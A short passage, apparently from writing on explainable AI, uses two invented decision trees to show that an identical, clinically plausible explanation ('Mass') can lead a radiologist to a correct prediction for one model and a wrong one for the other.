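A radiologist who trusted the explanation "Mass", which both invented decision trees displayed, would predict that the suspicion of cancer would disappear. That prediction would be right for tree A and wrong for tree B, even though the radiologist would have rated both explanations as equally clinically relevant.
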